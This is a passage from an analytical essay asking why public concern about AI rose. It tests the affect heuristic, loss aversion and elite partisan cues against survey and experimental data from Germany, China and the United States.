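For the loss of many jobs, this gives −34.2, and the actual average was −33.5. The two ratings explained 96.4% of the variation in value between scenarios. Benefit had the larger weight, which fits poorly with the idea that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. Perceived likelihood was not significantly related to value. For example, people thought criminal misuse and self-driving cars were about equally likely but valued them very differently. This is less surprising given that people were told to assume the scenario had come true when they rated its value.

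The 96.4% figure describes averages, and averaging inflates such figures. Suppose risk and benefit explained half of the variation in individual ratings of value, and personal quirks explained the other half. About 230 people rated each scenario, so averaging their answers would shrink the variance from quirks by a factor of about 230. Risk and benefit would then explain more than 99% of the variation, even though no individual rating had changed. Across people instead of scenarios, risk and benefit explained 82% of the differences in value. That figure also rests on averages, since each person's score combined 15 scenarios.

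The statements themselves explain part of the pattern. "Improves our health" describes a benefit and "is misused by criminals" describes a harm, so people could rate them at opposite ends of the scales without having any feeling about AI.

The layout of the questionnaire may have strengthened the link between risk and benefit ratings. Respondents made 75 of these ratings, and half of them finished the whole survey in under ten minutes. Someone working that fast might form one impression of a scenario and mark every scale to match. Ratings of personal risk and of harm to society correlated so closely (0.93) that the researchers dropped the ratings of harm to society. But the layout is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, found a stable link whether people rated risk and benefit together or separately.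 Finucane's students also finished one scale for all 23 items before they saw the other.

A harder problem is whether the good or bad feeling comes before or after the judgments of risk and benefit. Brauner and colleagues treat value as the result of weighing risk against benefit. According to the affect heuristic, the feeling comes first and produces both ratings, so a scale running from negative to positive measures that feeling almost directly. Either order would give the same correlations, so the German survey fits the affect heuristic no better than it fits the view that people thought about each scenario and reached a verdict.

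### AI experts and Chinese respondents

If people rely on feeling when they know little, the link between seeing more risk and seeing less benefit should be weaker among experts. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues put the same 71 scenarios to 119 academic AI researchers, most of them in Germany. The team's *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) compared 60 people from China with 52 from Germany. The last column of the table shows how strong the link was.

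| Group | Average risk | Average benefit | Average value | Risk–benefit correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German public (1,100) | 34.7 | −5.2 | −19.7 | −0.64 |
| AI experts (119) | 19.3 | 15.3 | −4.0 | −0.30 |
| Smaller German sample (52) | 18.4 | 7.1 | −11.9 | −0.34 |
| Chinese sample (60) | 3.5 | 21.5 | 19.7 | −0.50 |

The link was about half as strong among the experts as among the German public. Experts rated an AI that "knows everything about me" as riskier than the public did (74.4 against 60.8), but they also rated it as slightly useful (9.0), while the public gave it −22.0 for usefulness. Risk also had less influence on experts' ratings of overall value, with a weight of −0.195 against −0.361 for the public. Risk and benefit together explained 55% of the variation in experts' value ratings, compared with 82% for the public.

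Knowledge of AI may not be the reason, however. The link was almost as weak in the smaller German sample as among the experts, and the researchers had recruited these people through personal contacts, not for their expertise. Like the experts, they were young and educated. Their median age was 25 and most had a degree, while the median age in the public sample was 51.

The Chinese respondents saw less risk and more benefit than the Germans in the smaller sample, as they would if they felt more warmly about AI. The correlations of −0.50 and −0.34 are too close to count as a real difference in samples of this size. Across scenarios, the Chinese gave risk and benefit nearly equal weight in their verdicts (−0.463 and +0.484), while the Germans gave benefit about twice the weight of risk (+0.715 and −0.337).

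Risk and benefit did not explain the whole gap in value between the Chinese and German groups. For a scenario that scored zero on both, the researchers' equations give a value of about +10 in China and −10 in Germany. Brauner and colleagues suggest that trust in government may explain the remaining difference, but they did not measure it. Both groups were also small and made up of educated volunteers, so they are a poor guide to what people in either country think.

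### Changing how people feel about AI

Experiments can test the mechanism more directly by changing what people read about AI. In *Does integral affect influence intentions to use artificial intelligence*, Tong and Sopory (2019) randomly assigned 273 people to messages about AI that screens for skin cancer on its own. Some messages described the risk as high, low or uncertain, and others did the same for the benefit. Tong and Sopory measured the technology's perceived risk and benefit and, unlike Finucane's team, also measured positive and negative feelings toward it.

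People who read that the risk was uncertain felt worse about the AI and rated it as riskier and less beneficial than people who read that the risk was low. As the affect heuristic predicts, a message about risk also changed perceived benefit, and feelings changed along with both perceptions. These perceptions helped to explain whether people intended to use the screening when the message was about risk, but not when it was about benefits.

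Skin-cancer screening makes it hard to separate feeling from reasoning because the main risk of a test is a wrong diagnosis and its main benefit is a correct one. A reader who becomes less sure that the test is safe therefore has a good reason to think it less useful, regardless of feeling.

Neither this experiment nor the German surveys can show whether one-sided information about AI in general changes judgments of both risk and benefit. Tong and Sopory tested one medical use, and Brauner's team did not vary what people read. Repeating Finucane's second experiment for AI would require texts about dangers and benefits that have little to do with each other, such as fraud and drug discovery. It would also require a group that reads neither text and a measure of feeling taken before the ratings. The best evidence for the effect concerns nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives.

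### People who see both risk and benefit

The results of a large Chinese survey are harder to explain by a single feeling. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026) draws on face-to-face interviews with 10,294 adults across China between October 2024 and February 2025. Its main analysis covers the 6,617 who did not answer "do not know" to key questions, and relates four kinds of trust in automated technology to the benefits and risks they saw in AI. Each coefficient in the table adjusts for the other three kinds of trust and for how well people said they understood AI.

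| Kind of trust | Perceived benefit | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|
| General readiness to trust automated technology | +0.02 | +0.07 |
| Belief that it is competent | +0.13 | no clear link |
| Belief that it is well-meaning | +0.03 | −0.20 |
| Belief that it has integrity | +0.16 | no clear link |

Only one kind of trust, the belief that the technology is well-meaning, went with both more perceived benefit and less perceived risk. If trust worked through one good feeling, every kind should show this pattern. But people who thought the technology competent or principled saw more benefit and about as much risk as anyone else. Those who said they understood AI better saw more benefit and more risk. People who saw more risk were also slightly more willing to accept AI in their lives, with a correlation of 0.11.

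As in Germany, the questionnaire may explain some of this, but here it would bias the results in the opposite direction. The Chinese survey asked people how far they agreed with statements about AI's benefits and risks, so anyone inclined to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out would score high on both. The main analysis also leaves out more than a third of the sample, and people who answer "do not know" may be the most likely to rely on feeling.

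The two surveys also measured different kinds of judgment. German respondents gave each scenario one overall rating for risk, while Chinese respondents considered particular harms, such as lost jobs and invaded privacy. People might well rely on feeling for an overall judgment and still recognize particular harms in a technology they like.

In June 2026, 37% of Americans told Pew that they were equally concerned and excited about AI. People with strong feelings both ways could give that answer, but so could people with hardly any feelings about AI. Quinnipiac's poll is more informative because it asked about each feeling separately, and at least 15% of Americans reported both.

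The affect heuristic allows for mixed feelings, because Finucane and colleagues accept that people can attach both good and bad feelings to the same thing. But if those feelings merge into one mild feeling, ambivalent people should rate both risk and benefit as moderate. If they rate both as high, they are not basing both judgments on a single feeling. Pollsters could check this by asking people with mixed feelings about AI to rate its risks and benefits separately.

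### Can feeling explain the jump in 2023?

The affect heuristic is a lasting habit of mind, so it cannot explain the jump by itself. Americans' feelings about AI would have had to change, and judgments of risk and benefit do not usually shift much on their own. *The inverse relation between risks and benefits* cites a study that measured these judgments twice, two years apart, and found them moderately stable. If feelings about AI soured within eight months, something must have caused the change.

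News could still have affected people's views of AI through their feelings. A frightening story about chatbots and fraud gives readers a reason to think AI is riskier. If it also makes them dislike AI, they may come to think less of AI in medicine, even though the story wasn't about medicine. The affect heuristic can explain why their view of medical AI changed, and the story explains why it changed in 2023.

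Pew's figures fit this pattern but are weak evidence for it. The share of Americans who were more excited than concerned fell as concern rose, but Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement in a single question, so when one answer becomes more common, others must become less common. To test whether people who came to feel worse about AI's risks also came to see less benefit in it, researchers would need separate questions about risk and benefit, asked before and after the jump in concern.

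Later differences between groups and topics are also hard to explain with a single feeling about AI. Since 2023, concern has risen among adults under 30 and fallen among those aged 50 to 64, and the affect heuristic doesn't explain why their feelings would have moved in opposite directions. In Annenberg's data, heavy users of AI were less negative than non-users about AI in education but roughly as negative about jobs and privacy. If heavy users had a general liking for AI, they should have been less negative about all three.

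A defender can answer that people have separate feelings about AI in schools, at work and in the handling of their data. This is plausible and fits the German survey, in which views varied widely between scenarios. But the defender must then explain where each feeling comes from. These feelings most likely come from the benefits and harms that people expect in each area. If so, feeling is a step between people's reasons and their survey answers.

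### What good news should do

If people judge AI's risk by their general feeling about it, a story about AI helping doctors find tumors should make it seem less dangerous, even if the story does not mention danger. The review *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* raises the same possibility for technologies in general. The best available estimate of the effect, from the replication by Efendic and colleagues, is modest. Reading only about a technology's benefits lowered its perceived risk by 0.62 points on a 10-point scale, and people gave their ratings immediately after reading.

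Bad news had a larger effect in the same experiment, lowering perceived benefit by about a point. A campaign about one danger of AI might therefore lower people's opinion of unrelated uses. Campaigners who want people to take AI fraud seriously and still use AI for medical screening would have to make both points.

Good news may also do less to improve people's feelings about AI than about a technology in which they see no benefit. The same review describes a European survey in which 60% of respondents saw risks but no benefits in genetically modified food. Many Americans, by contrast, already find that chatbots help their productivity, so they may learn little from another story about something AI does well.

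Even when good news lowers perceived risk, it gives people no information about that risk. Readers of the story about tumors learn nothing about fraud or job losses. If they worry less about either afterward, their concern reflects what they know less accurately than it did before.

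## Loss aversion

A loss-averse person might see plenty of benefit in AI and still oppose it, because they give more weight to the possible losses than to the gains. This differs from judging AI by a bad feeling, which will lead a person to see little benefit in it. Loss aversion comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 to describe how people actually choose between risky options.

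Kahneman and Tversky argued that people care about changes from their reference point, usually their present situation, whereas economists had assumed that people care about how well off they end up. Suppose one worker's pay falls from $60,000 to $50,000 and another's rises from $40,000 to $50,000. They now earn the same, but if the theory is right, the $10,000 loss hurts the first worker more than the $10,000 gain pleases the second.

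### Two ways to arrive at −20

Prospect theory converts gains and losses into values using a value function. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, use a standard version, in which x is the change from the reference point:

v(x) = x^ρ for a gain

v(x) = −λ × (−x)^ρ for a loss

The loss-aversion coefficient, λ (lambda), is the weight people give to losses relative to gains. At λ = 2, a loss counts twice as much as a gain of the same size. At λ = 1, the two count equally. People with a λ below 1, who give more weight to gains, are called loss tolerant. The exponent ρ (rho) determines how quickly additional amounts lose value. If ρ is 0.5, a gain of 400 has a value of 20, only twice the value of a gain of 100.

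People already have jobs, skills and some privacy, so they would count it as a loss if AI took these away. They don't yet have the new cures and faster economic growth that AI could bring, so they would count these as gains. A loss-averse public would therefore want the potential gains from AI to be considerably larger than the potential losses.

Suppose someone believes AI has a 60% chance of making them better off by 100 and a 40% chance of making them worse off by 100, in whatever unit they care about. Their expected gain is 20. The table shows how AI looks to this person and to three others, with ρ set to 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

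| Weight on losses (λ) | Believed chance of a gain | Calculation | Value of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60 − 1 × 40 | +20 |
| 2 | 60% | 60 − 2 × 40 | −20 |
| 1.4 | 50% | 50 − 1.4 × 50 | −20 |
| 1 | 40% | 40 − 1 × 60 | −20 |

The last three people oppose AI equally strongly. The person with λ = 2 expects AI to do more good than harm but is loss averse. The person who puts the chance of a gain at 40% is pessimistic but gives losses no extra weight. The results of a poll that records only opposition would look the same for all three, and most polls on AI record little more. Annenberg's respondents predicted that AI would harm personal privacy, but their prediction doesn't show how heavily they would weigh that loss.

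Researchers could separate loss aversion from pessimism by setting the odds themselves. Participants might read that an AI system has a stated chance of creating 100 jobs in their town and will otherwise destroy 100. People who weigh losses and gains equally (λ = 1) should accept the system once the chance of a gain passes 50%, and people who weigh losses twice as heavily (λ = 2) only once it passes 67%. These thresholds hold for any value of ρ because the gain and the loss are the same size. To measure pessimism, researchers would also ask participants to estimate the chance that real AI will create more jobs than it destroys.

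The experiment would also need to identify people who dislike any gamble, even one with no possible loss. Researchers could do this by asking participants to choose between a certain gain of 100 jobs and a 50% chance of gaining 200. Some participants might not believe the stated odds, so researchers would also have to ask what odds they assumed when they answered.

### How many people are loss averse?

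Kahneman and Tversky thought most people dislike an even bet with equal stakes. Chapman and colleagues tested this in surveys of the US population and found that only about half of Americans are loss averse. In their main survey, in early 2020, 1,000 adults made choices for real money. Later, 437 University of Pittsburgh students faced very similar choices. The researchers also asked 87 experts, mostly economists, to predict the results. The table shows the percentage who chose each gamble.

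| Gamble and alternative | US adults | Students | Experts' prediction for US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of gaining $10 or losing $12, or no change | 60% | 28% | 30% |
| Even chance of $15 or nothing, or $5.90 for certain | 39% | 49% | 56% |

The first gamble loses a dollar on average, yet most US adults accepted it. Someone with ρ = 1 would accept it only if their λ was below 0.83. The second gamble contains no loss and pays $7.50 on average, but most adults preferred the certain $5.90, so a liking for gambling does not fully explain why most accepted the first. Chapman and colleagues used longer sets of questions to estimate λ for each person and classified between 47% and 57% of the population as loss tolerant, depending on the survey and the number of questions.

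The best defense of loss aversion is that many studies have found it. *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?* (Bizer, Filiz and colleagues, 2024) reports that a meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average λ between 1.8 and 2.1. Colin Camerer, an economist who co-wrote that meta-analysis, is also one of Chapman's co-authors.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. If half of a population had a λ of 0.5 and the other half a λ of 3.5, the average would be 2 even though half were loss tolerant. Many earlier studies also used students, who were mostly loss averse in Chapman's data too. Some earlier studies could hardly have detected loss tolerance. One study of a general population offered participants 56 gambles, none of which lost money on average, so nobody could accept an unfavorable bet.

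Chapman's result is hard to explain by saying that participants didn't mind losing points the researchers had just given them, because the students were in the same position and mostly refused the gamble. The size of the stakes is a bigger problem for applying the result to AI, because a person who isn't bothered by a $12 loss may feel very differently about losing a career.

Reluctance to give up a job or a skill may also be a separate trait. Most of Chapman's participants showed the endowment effect, meaning they valued a thing more highly if they already owned it. Economists usually explain this effect by loss aversion, but it was unrelated to λ in these surveys. Someone could therefore be reluctant to lose a job or a skill to AI even if they were happy to gamble with money.

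About half of Americans are loss averse and about half are more concerned than excited about AI, but the limited evidence gives little reason to think they are the same people. In Chapman's survey, more educated people tended to be more loss averse (a correlation of 0.16 with λ), while a 2023 survey of Americans and Canadians found that those with degrees saw less risk in AI. But degrees may also protect people's jobs, which could hide an effect of loss aversion. A survey that measured λ and concern about AI in the same people would be a better test.

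### Automation in four countries

The closest experiments on automation described both gains and losses, but none compared gains and losses that differed only in direction. For *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (2024), Magistro, Loewen and colleagues surveyed 8,033 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Participants read about a manufacturer introducing new computer-based technology and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that its decision was fair.

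One randomly chosen group read only that up to 150 jobs would be lost and the remaining workers would be paid less. A second group read in general terms that some jobs would disappear, others would appear, and prices might fall. A third saw four tables with exact figures for jobs, pay and prices. The average fairness rating was 3.23 in the first group, 3.68 in the second and 3.37 in the third.

However loss-averse people are (whatever their λ), they should find automation fairer after hearing about its benefits, so the higher fairness ratings after reading about the trade-offs are not evidence of loss aversion. The costs-only text also quoted an employee who called the change devastating, so the texts differed in tone as well as content. The texts did not change participants' views on what governments should do about automation, and retraining workers was the most popular policy in every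 group.

More surprisingly, participants rated the vague trade-off about as highly as the most favorable combination of prices and jobs in the tables (3.60). Magistro and colleagues suggest that people who saw no figures imagined a better outcome than the average table described. If so, these participants were not pessimistic by default, at least about a manufacturer's new technology in 2022.

The researchers also varied each figure in the tables at random to measure how much each change affected perceived fairness. The table shows the results from Magistro and colleagues' appendix, using the US and Canadian salaries.

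| Change in the table | Effect on fairness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Price falls by 50% instead of staying the same | +0.33 |
| Price falls by 20% instead of staying the same | +0.24 |
| Firm adds 150 high-skilled jobs instead of none | +0.10 |
| Firm adds 50 high-skilled jobs instead of none | +0.08 |
| Firm cuts 150 low-skilled jobs instead of 50 | −0.08 |
| Low-skilled pay falls to $20,000 instead of $25,000 | −0.08 |
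| High-skilled pay rises to $150,000 instead of $125,000 | −0.01 (no clear effect) |

Magistro and colleagues point out that people reacted to deeper pay cuts but not to larger pay rises, and consider this consistent with prospect theory. But all the cuts fell on factory workers who had earned $30,000, and all the rises went to specialists who had earned $100,000. Someone with no loss aversion (λ = 1) who cared more about low-paid workers would give the same answers.

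The results for jobs don't look like loss aversion. Cutting another 100 jobs lowered fairness by about as much as adding 50 jobs raised it. If losses counted twice as much as equal gains (λ = 2) and effects grew in proportion to the number of jobs (ρ = 1), the cut should have had four times the effect. The comparison is rough because the jobs were of different kinds. The firm was also already cutting 50 jobs, so people may have become less sensitive to further losses.

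In the 2022 experiment, American participants reacted only to prices, with no clear response to changes in jobs or pay. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, reports a later experiment on generative AI in which 6,000 Americans and Canadians were likewise at least as sensitive to prices as to jobs. One might expect people preoccupied with losses to care more about jobs. However, the 2022 participants were judging how a firm treated strangers, and loss aversion is mainly a theory of how people weigh their own gains and losses.

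### Disliking risk without fearing loss

Sophie Borwein and colleagues came closer to the experiment needed to separate loss aversion from pessimism, because they told participants the odds of a good outcome. Their paper, *Explaining women's skepticism toward artificial intelligence* (2026), uses a November 2023 survey of 3,049 Americans and Canadians. According to Hedrih's *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds* (2026), participants read about a company adopting generative AI, and the researchers varied the chance that this would benefit its workforce overall.

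The chance of a net gain in jobs ranged from 100% down to 30%, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*. When the gain was certain, women supported adoption almost as strongly as men. At 30%, support averaged 2.63 out of five among women and 2.98 among men.

Borwein and colleagues attribute the gap partly to risk aversion, a preference for a sure outcome over a gamble with the same average payoff. To measure it, they asked participants to choose between a guaranteed $1,000 and a 50% chance of winning $2,000. At ρ = 0.5, the value function gives:

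guaranteed $1,000: 1,000^0.5 ≈ 31.6

50% chance of $2,000: 0.5 × 2,000^0.5 ≈ 22.4

This person takes the guaranteed money. Their λ doesn't appear in either calculation, because the worst outcome is winning nothing. The question therefore measures risk aversion rather than loss aversion, unless the person already thinks of the $1,000 as theirs, in which case winning nothing would feel like a loss. Risk aversion and loss aversion are poor guides to each other. In Chapman's main survey, 89% of loss-tolerant people were also risk averse.

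Women chose the guaranteed money more often than men did. They also agreed more strongly that generative AI's risks outweigh its benefits, averaging 4.87 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 4.38 for men. Women saw more risk in AI than men did among people who preferred the guaranteed money, but women and men who took the gamble saw similar risk.

If risk aversion explained the whole gender gap, women and men who made the same choice should have given similar ratings in both groups. Risk-averse women may be more strongly risk averse than risk-averse men, but a single choice cannot show this. Borwein and colleagues also point to women's greater exposure to job loss, because women hold more of the clerical and administrative jobs that AI might replace.

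The story about the company is harder to classify than the money question. ScienceBlog's *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men* describes the odds as the chance that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. The alternative could therefore be a net loss of jobs, and loss aversion (λ) might then affect the answers.

Support should fall as the odds get worse even among people who weigh losses and gains equally (λ = 1), because their expected gain shrinks. It should fall faster among people with a higher λ, but support should be the same in both groups when a gain is certain. Women's answers differed from men's in this way. However, risk aversion would produce the same pattern, and women in Chapman's survey were at most slightly more loss averse than men.

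Women may also have been more doubtful that AI has any benefits. Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026) reports that when researchers asked participants to describe AI's benefits in their own words, women were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than men to say they didn't know what these were. They were also 2 to 3 points more likely to be unsure or to say there were none. A person who can't think of a benefit has little to set against the risks, even if they don't weigh losses more heavily than gains.

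Such beliefs are common among both men and women. In a separate survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, Borwein, Magistro and Alvarez found that a significant part of the public expects AI to harm consumers and replace workers' skills. People who expect this have reason to oppose AI however loss-averse they are.

### Comparing risks with benefits

In the German survey, benefit had a larger weight (0.710) than risk (0.504). This does not necessarily count against loss aversion, because each weight is the effect of one point on a rating scale, and a point of risk might not represent as large an outcome as a point of benefit.

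If a point on the risk scale represented half as much harm as a point on the benefit scale represented good, equal amounts of harm and good would have weights of 1.008 and 0.710, giving a λ of about 1.4. Other assumptions about the scales could give any value of λ. The risk ratings may also already include loss aversion, if people who especially disliked losses rated the risk higher.

The German weights are therefore no evidence for or against loss aversion. To estimate λ, researchers need gains and losses in the same unit, such as dollars or jobs of the same kind. Asking people how many new jobs would make up for losing 100 similar ones would reveal more than asking them to rate risk and benefit separately.

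### What could have changed in 2023

As far as anyone can tell, Americans did not suddenly become more loss averse in 2023. Chapman's team surveyed the same people twice, about six months apart, and found that 55% were loss tolerant the first time and 54% the second. Individual estimates of λ were less stable, with a correlation of 0.38 between the two surveys, but the changes almost canceled out. Loss aversion alone therefore cannot have caused the jump in concern.

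Loss aversion could still have magnified the effect of bad news. In the earlier example of a possible gain or loss of 100, suppose that news stories lower a person's estimate of the chance of a gain from 70% to 60%. At λ = 1, the value of AI to that person falls from +40 to +20, and they still favor it. At λ = 2, it falls from +10 to −20, and they go from mildly favoring AI to opposing it.

Loss aversion can do more than magnify people's reaction to news only if their reference point has moved. People can measure losses from what they expect to have as well as from what they already have. A computer science student who only hopes for a programming job will see missing out on it as a gain that didn't happen. Once the student counts on the job, missing out becomes a loss, and at λ = 2 it matters twice as much.

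Such a shift in the reference point might help explain why concern has risen among adults under 30, many of whom are planning careers, but only if their expectations rose before AI threatened them. Polls on AI do not track those expectations. The simpler explanation is that young people now think AI is more likely to take the jobs they want, which requires neither a change in the reference point nor loss aversion.

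Reference points can also shift in AI's favor. People who use a chatbot every day may come to treat it as part of normal life, so that a ban would feel like a loss. If this happened widely, loss aversion would eventually make people defend AI. There is no sign of this yet in the national figure, because concern has not fallen as chatbots have spread.

### Gain wording and loss wording

If people are loss averse, the prospect of losing 100 jobs to AI should raise concern more than the prospect of gaining 100 jobs lowers it. Supporters of AI could also present going without it as a loss. A hospital might tell patients that AI screening will find 20 more cancers, or that without it doctors will miss those 20. The facts are the same, but the second message should win more support. Bizer and colleagues cite earlier research in which loss-focused messages were better at persuading women to examine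 their breasts for cancer.

However, their own experiment on algorithms found the opposite of what loss aversion predicts. In spring 2024, 200 students at a German university earned money by solving a tedious coding task. Each student then chose whether an algorithm or a human expert would make an investment decision for them. The algorithm had a 70% chance of a good result, compared with 60% for the expert.

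Half of the students had earned €5 and stood to lose €3 if the investment went badly. The others had earned €2 and stood to gain €3 if it went well. Everyone ended up with either €2 or €5, with identical odds, so only the reference point differed. In both versions, the algorithm was worth €0.30 more on average than the human expert. At λ = 2 and ρ = 1, that advantage should have counted double for students who faced a loss, so fewer of them should have rejected the algorithm. But 23% of them chose the human expert, compared with 9% of those who faced a gain.

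The result shows that the reference point can affect whether people accept an algorithm, but the extra weight people give to losses does not explain how. Bizer and colleagues suggest that the threat of a loss makes a decision feel more serious, and that people are more reluctant to leave serious decisions to an algorithm. They advise anyone promoting algorithms to stress gains. This advice has limited support, because it is based on one experiment with small stakes in which only 32 of the 200 students chose the expert.

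Warnings about AI may work differently, because they present the technology as the source of a loss rather than a way to avoid one. Experiments on how news stories frame AI give more direct evidence about such messages, but a difference between gain and loss wording would not by itself establish loss aversion. If loss aversion is responsible, the loss wording should have a larger effect on people with a high λ and little or no additional effect on the loss-tolerant half of the public. Researchers could check this by measuring each participant's λ before showing them the message.

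## Cues from politicians, experts and the news

According to the elite-cue account, people's concern about AI comes from people they trust, rather than from their own dread, feelings or loss aversion. If so, concern should rise when prominent people warn about AI and fall among a politician's followers when that politician welcomes it, even if the technology stays the same.

### How cues spread

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that people rarely have fixed attitudes on specific issues. When a pollster asks a question, they put together an answer from the ideas that come to mind most easily, and political elites strongly influence which ideas those are.

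Zaller's model has three steps, which he calls receive, accept and sample. People who follow politics closely receive more messages. They accept or reject each message largely according to who sent it. Later, when a pollster calls, they sample from the messages they have accepted. The first two steps give a simple formula:

chance of persuasion = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it once received

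The table applies the formula to a warning about AI, using invented percentages. Inattentive people accept the warning at the same rate whoever gives it, because they often don't notice the speaker's party.

| Who gives the warning | Listener | Receives | Accepts | Persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of both parties | Attentive, either party | 90% | 70% | 63% |
| Leaders of both parties | Inattentive, either party | 20% | 70% | 14% |
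| Democratic leaders only | Attentive Democrat | 90% | 70% | 63% |
| Democratic leaders only | Attentive Republican | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Democratic leaders only | Inattentive, either party | 20% | 70% | 14% |

Attentive Democrats and Republicans shift their opinions in the same direction when leaders agree, and they shift further than everyone else. When leaders split, the opinions of attentive Democrats and Republicans move apart, while inattentive people hardly react.

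Zaller's chapter *The mainstream and polarization effects* (1992) gives an example from late summer 1971, when President Nixon, a Republican, announced wage and price controls, a major departure from his administration's policy. Commentators across the political spectrum praised the decision. Almost overnight, support for controls among Republican activists rose from 37% to 82%. Democratic activists changed little, since most of them already favored controls, and support among the public as a whole rose about 10 points over the following weeks. Republican activists had presumably heard the case for price controls before, so they most likely changed their minds because a president from their own party had adopted the policy.

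Twenty years after the book, Zaller (2012) concluded in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* that he had overstated the influence of elites. Politicians often choose positions that they expect the public to like, so their cues can reflect public opinion as well as shape it. Zaller also accepted evidence that voters repeat their party's line in surveys but give it little weight when they vote. A Republican who tells a pollster that AI is nothing to worry about might therefore be expressing party loyalty more than a lack of concern.

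*Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) tested how far a leader's position can block an argument. Researchers showed Americans arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues, in some cases adding that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view. The arguments were about as persuasive either way. According to David Rand, one of the researchers, people treated the leader's position and the argument as separate pieces of evidence and took both into account.

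### Concern by party

The table shows how concern changed among supporters of each party in Pew's surveys. Most of the figures come from *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025), and they count independents with the party they lean toward. The Republican figure for 2021 is an estimate based on the gap of about 15 points that Tech Brew (2025) reported for that year.

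| More concerned than excited | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | about 46% |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% |

Between 2021 and 2023, concern about AI rose by 15 points among Democrats and about 13 among Republicans. In Zaller's model, supporters of both parties move together like this when leading figures agree, and politicians had not yet turned AI into a party issue. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators and studied AI laws in three states. They found that lawmakers could cooperate across party lines between 2019 and 2022 partly because neither party had an established position to defend.

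But a lack of disagreement among leading figures does not mean they were all alarmed. ChatGPT also reached both Democrats and Republicans, who could have become worried by trying it or hearing what it could do. If people were following leading figures, concern should have risen most among those who pay close attention to public affairs, but if they were reacting to the technology, it should have risen most among those who used it or saw it threaten their work.

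Cues also don't easily explain why Republicans were so much more concerned than Democrats in 2021, before national leaders had made AI a party issue. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which draws on surveys from 2022 and 2023, found that Republican local policymakers were less supportive than Democratic ones of AI regulation in general, of safety rules, and of audits for bias in hiring. These Republican officials may still have been worried about AI, but Republican voters were hardly learning from them that it needed restraining.

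The convergence after 2023 fits the cue account better. Republican concern fell by 9 points while Democratic concern rose by 5. Between the two surveys, Trump returned to the White House and embraced AI, which Axios suggests may have reassured some Republicans. But the surveys were almost two years apart, so it is unclear when Republican concern fell. Pew asked the same question in August 2024, and results by party from that survey would help to show whether Republicans had become less concerned before Trump won.

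Republicans could also have become less worried about AI without copying Trump's opinion of it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that Democrats now have less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. Someone who trusts the administration to deal with problems has less reason to worry about them. Some voters also changed parties, so the Republicans of 2025 were not all the same people as those of 2023.

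Party cannot account for the way age groups diverged. Suppose that 60% of adults under 30 lean Democratic and 40% lean Republican, and that their concern changed only as much as their party's did. Between 2023 and 2025 it would have changed by:

0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 9 = −0.6 points

Concern among adults under 30 rose by 5 points. If people aged 50 to 64 were evenly split between the parties, their concern would be expected to fall by 2 points, but it fell by 7. The influence may partly run from voters to parties. Younger voters lean left, and Axios suggests that their fears about entry-level jobs are one reason for the growing gap between the parties' views of AI companies.

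### Where the parties differ in 2026

The gap between Democrats and Republicans depends on the question. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's June and July survey, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States, but 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate it. Party cues could produce that pattern, since the parties have argued about regulation for decades. But in September YouGov found a wide gap over risk too, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious. The parties may have begun to move apart over the summer, or people may answer YouGov's question differently, and telling which would require asking the same question again.

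Annenberg also asked about AI's impact on particular areas, some in the spring and others in the summer. The table shows the percentage who expected a negative impact on each.

| Area | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | 58 | 37 | 21 |
| Employment and jobs | 66 | 50 | 16 |
| The economy | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| Education | 46 | 33 | 13 |
| Personal privacy | 74 | 65 | 9 |
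| Children's safety online | 66 | 57 | 9 |
| Mental health | 52 | 46 | 6 |
| Medical research | 17 | 13 | 4 |

The gap is widest on the environment, where the parties were already far apart before AI became a concern. Jacobson and colleagues argue that AI policy became more partisan as it was linked to subjects on which each party had a settled position. Something similar may be happening among voters. A Democrat who has long heard party leaders warn about pollution can apply those warnings to AI's use of electricity without knowing what other Democrats think about AI. This would be an indirect cue, and hard to distinguish from the person's own values.

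Opinion on data centers, the buildings that house the computers behind AI, fits the account badly. Between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Both increases are too large to be explained by chance. Republican opposition grew even though a Republican president's administration wanted to build more AI infrastructure. Republicans may have listened to local politicians instead, or thought about their electricity bills.

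Republican voters have also resisted their leaders on regulation. Trump's administration has tried to block states from regulating AI. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that Trump voters in Republican-leaning states were less likely to support candidates who backed this policy, and more likely to support candidates who would protect children from AI. The institute campaigns against the policy, so its choice of questions deserves some caution, but the result agrees with Annenberg's finding that most Republicans want more regulation.

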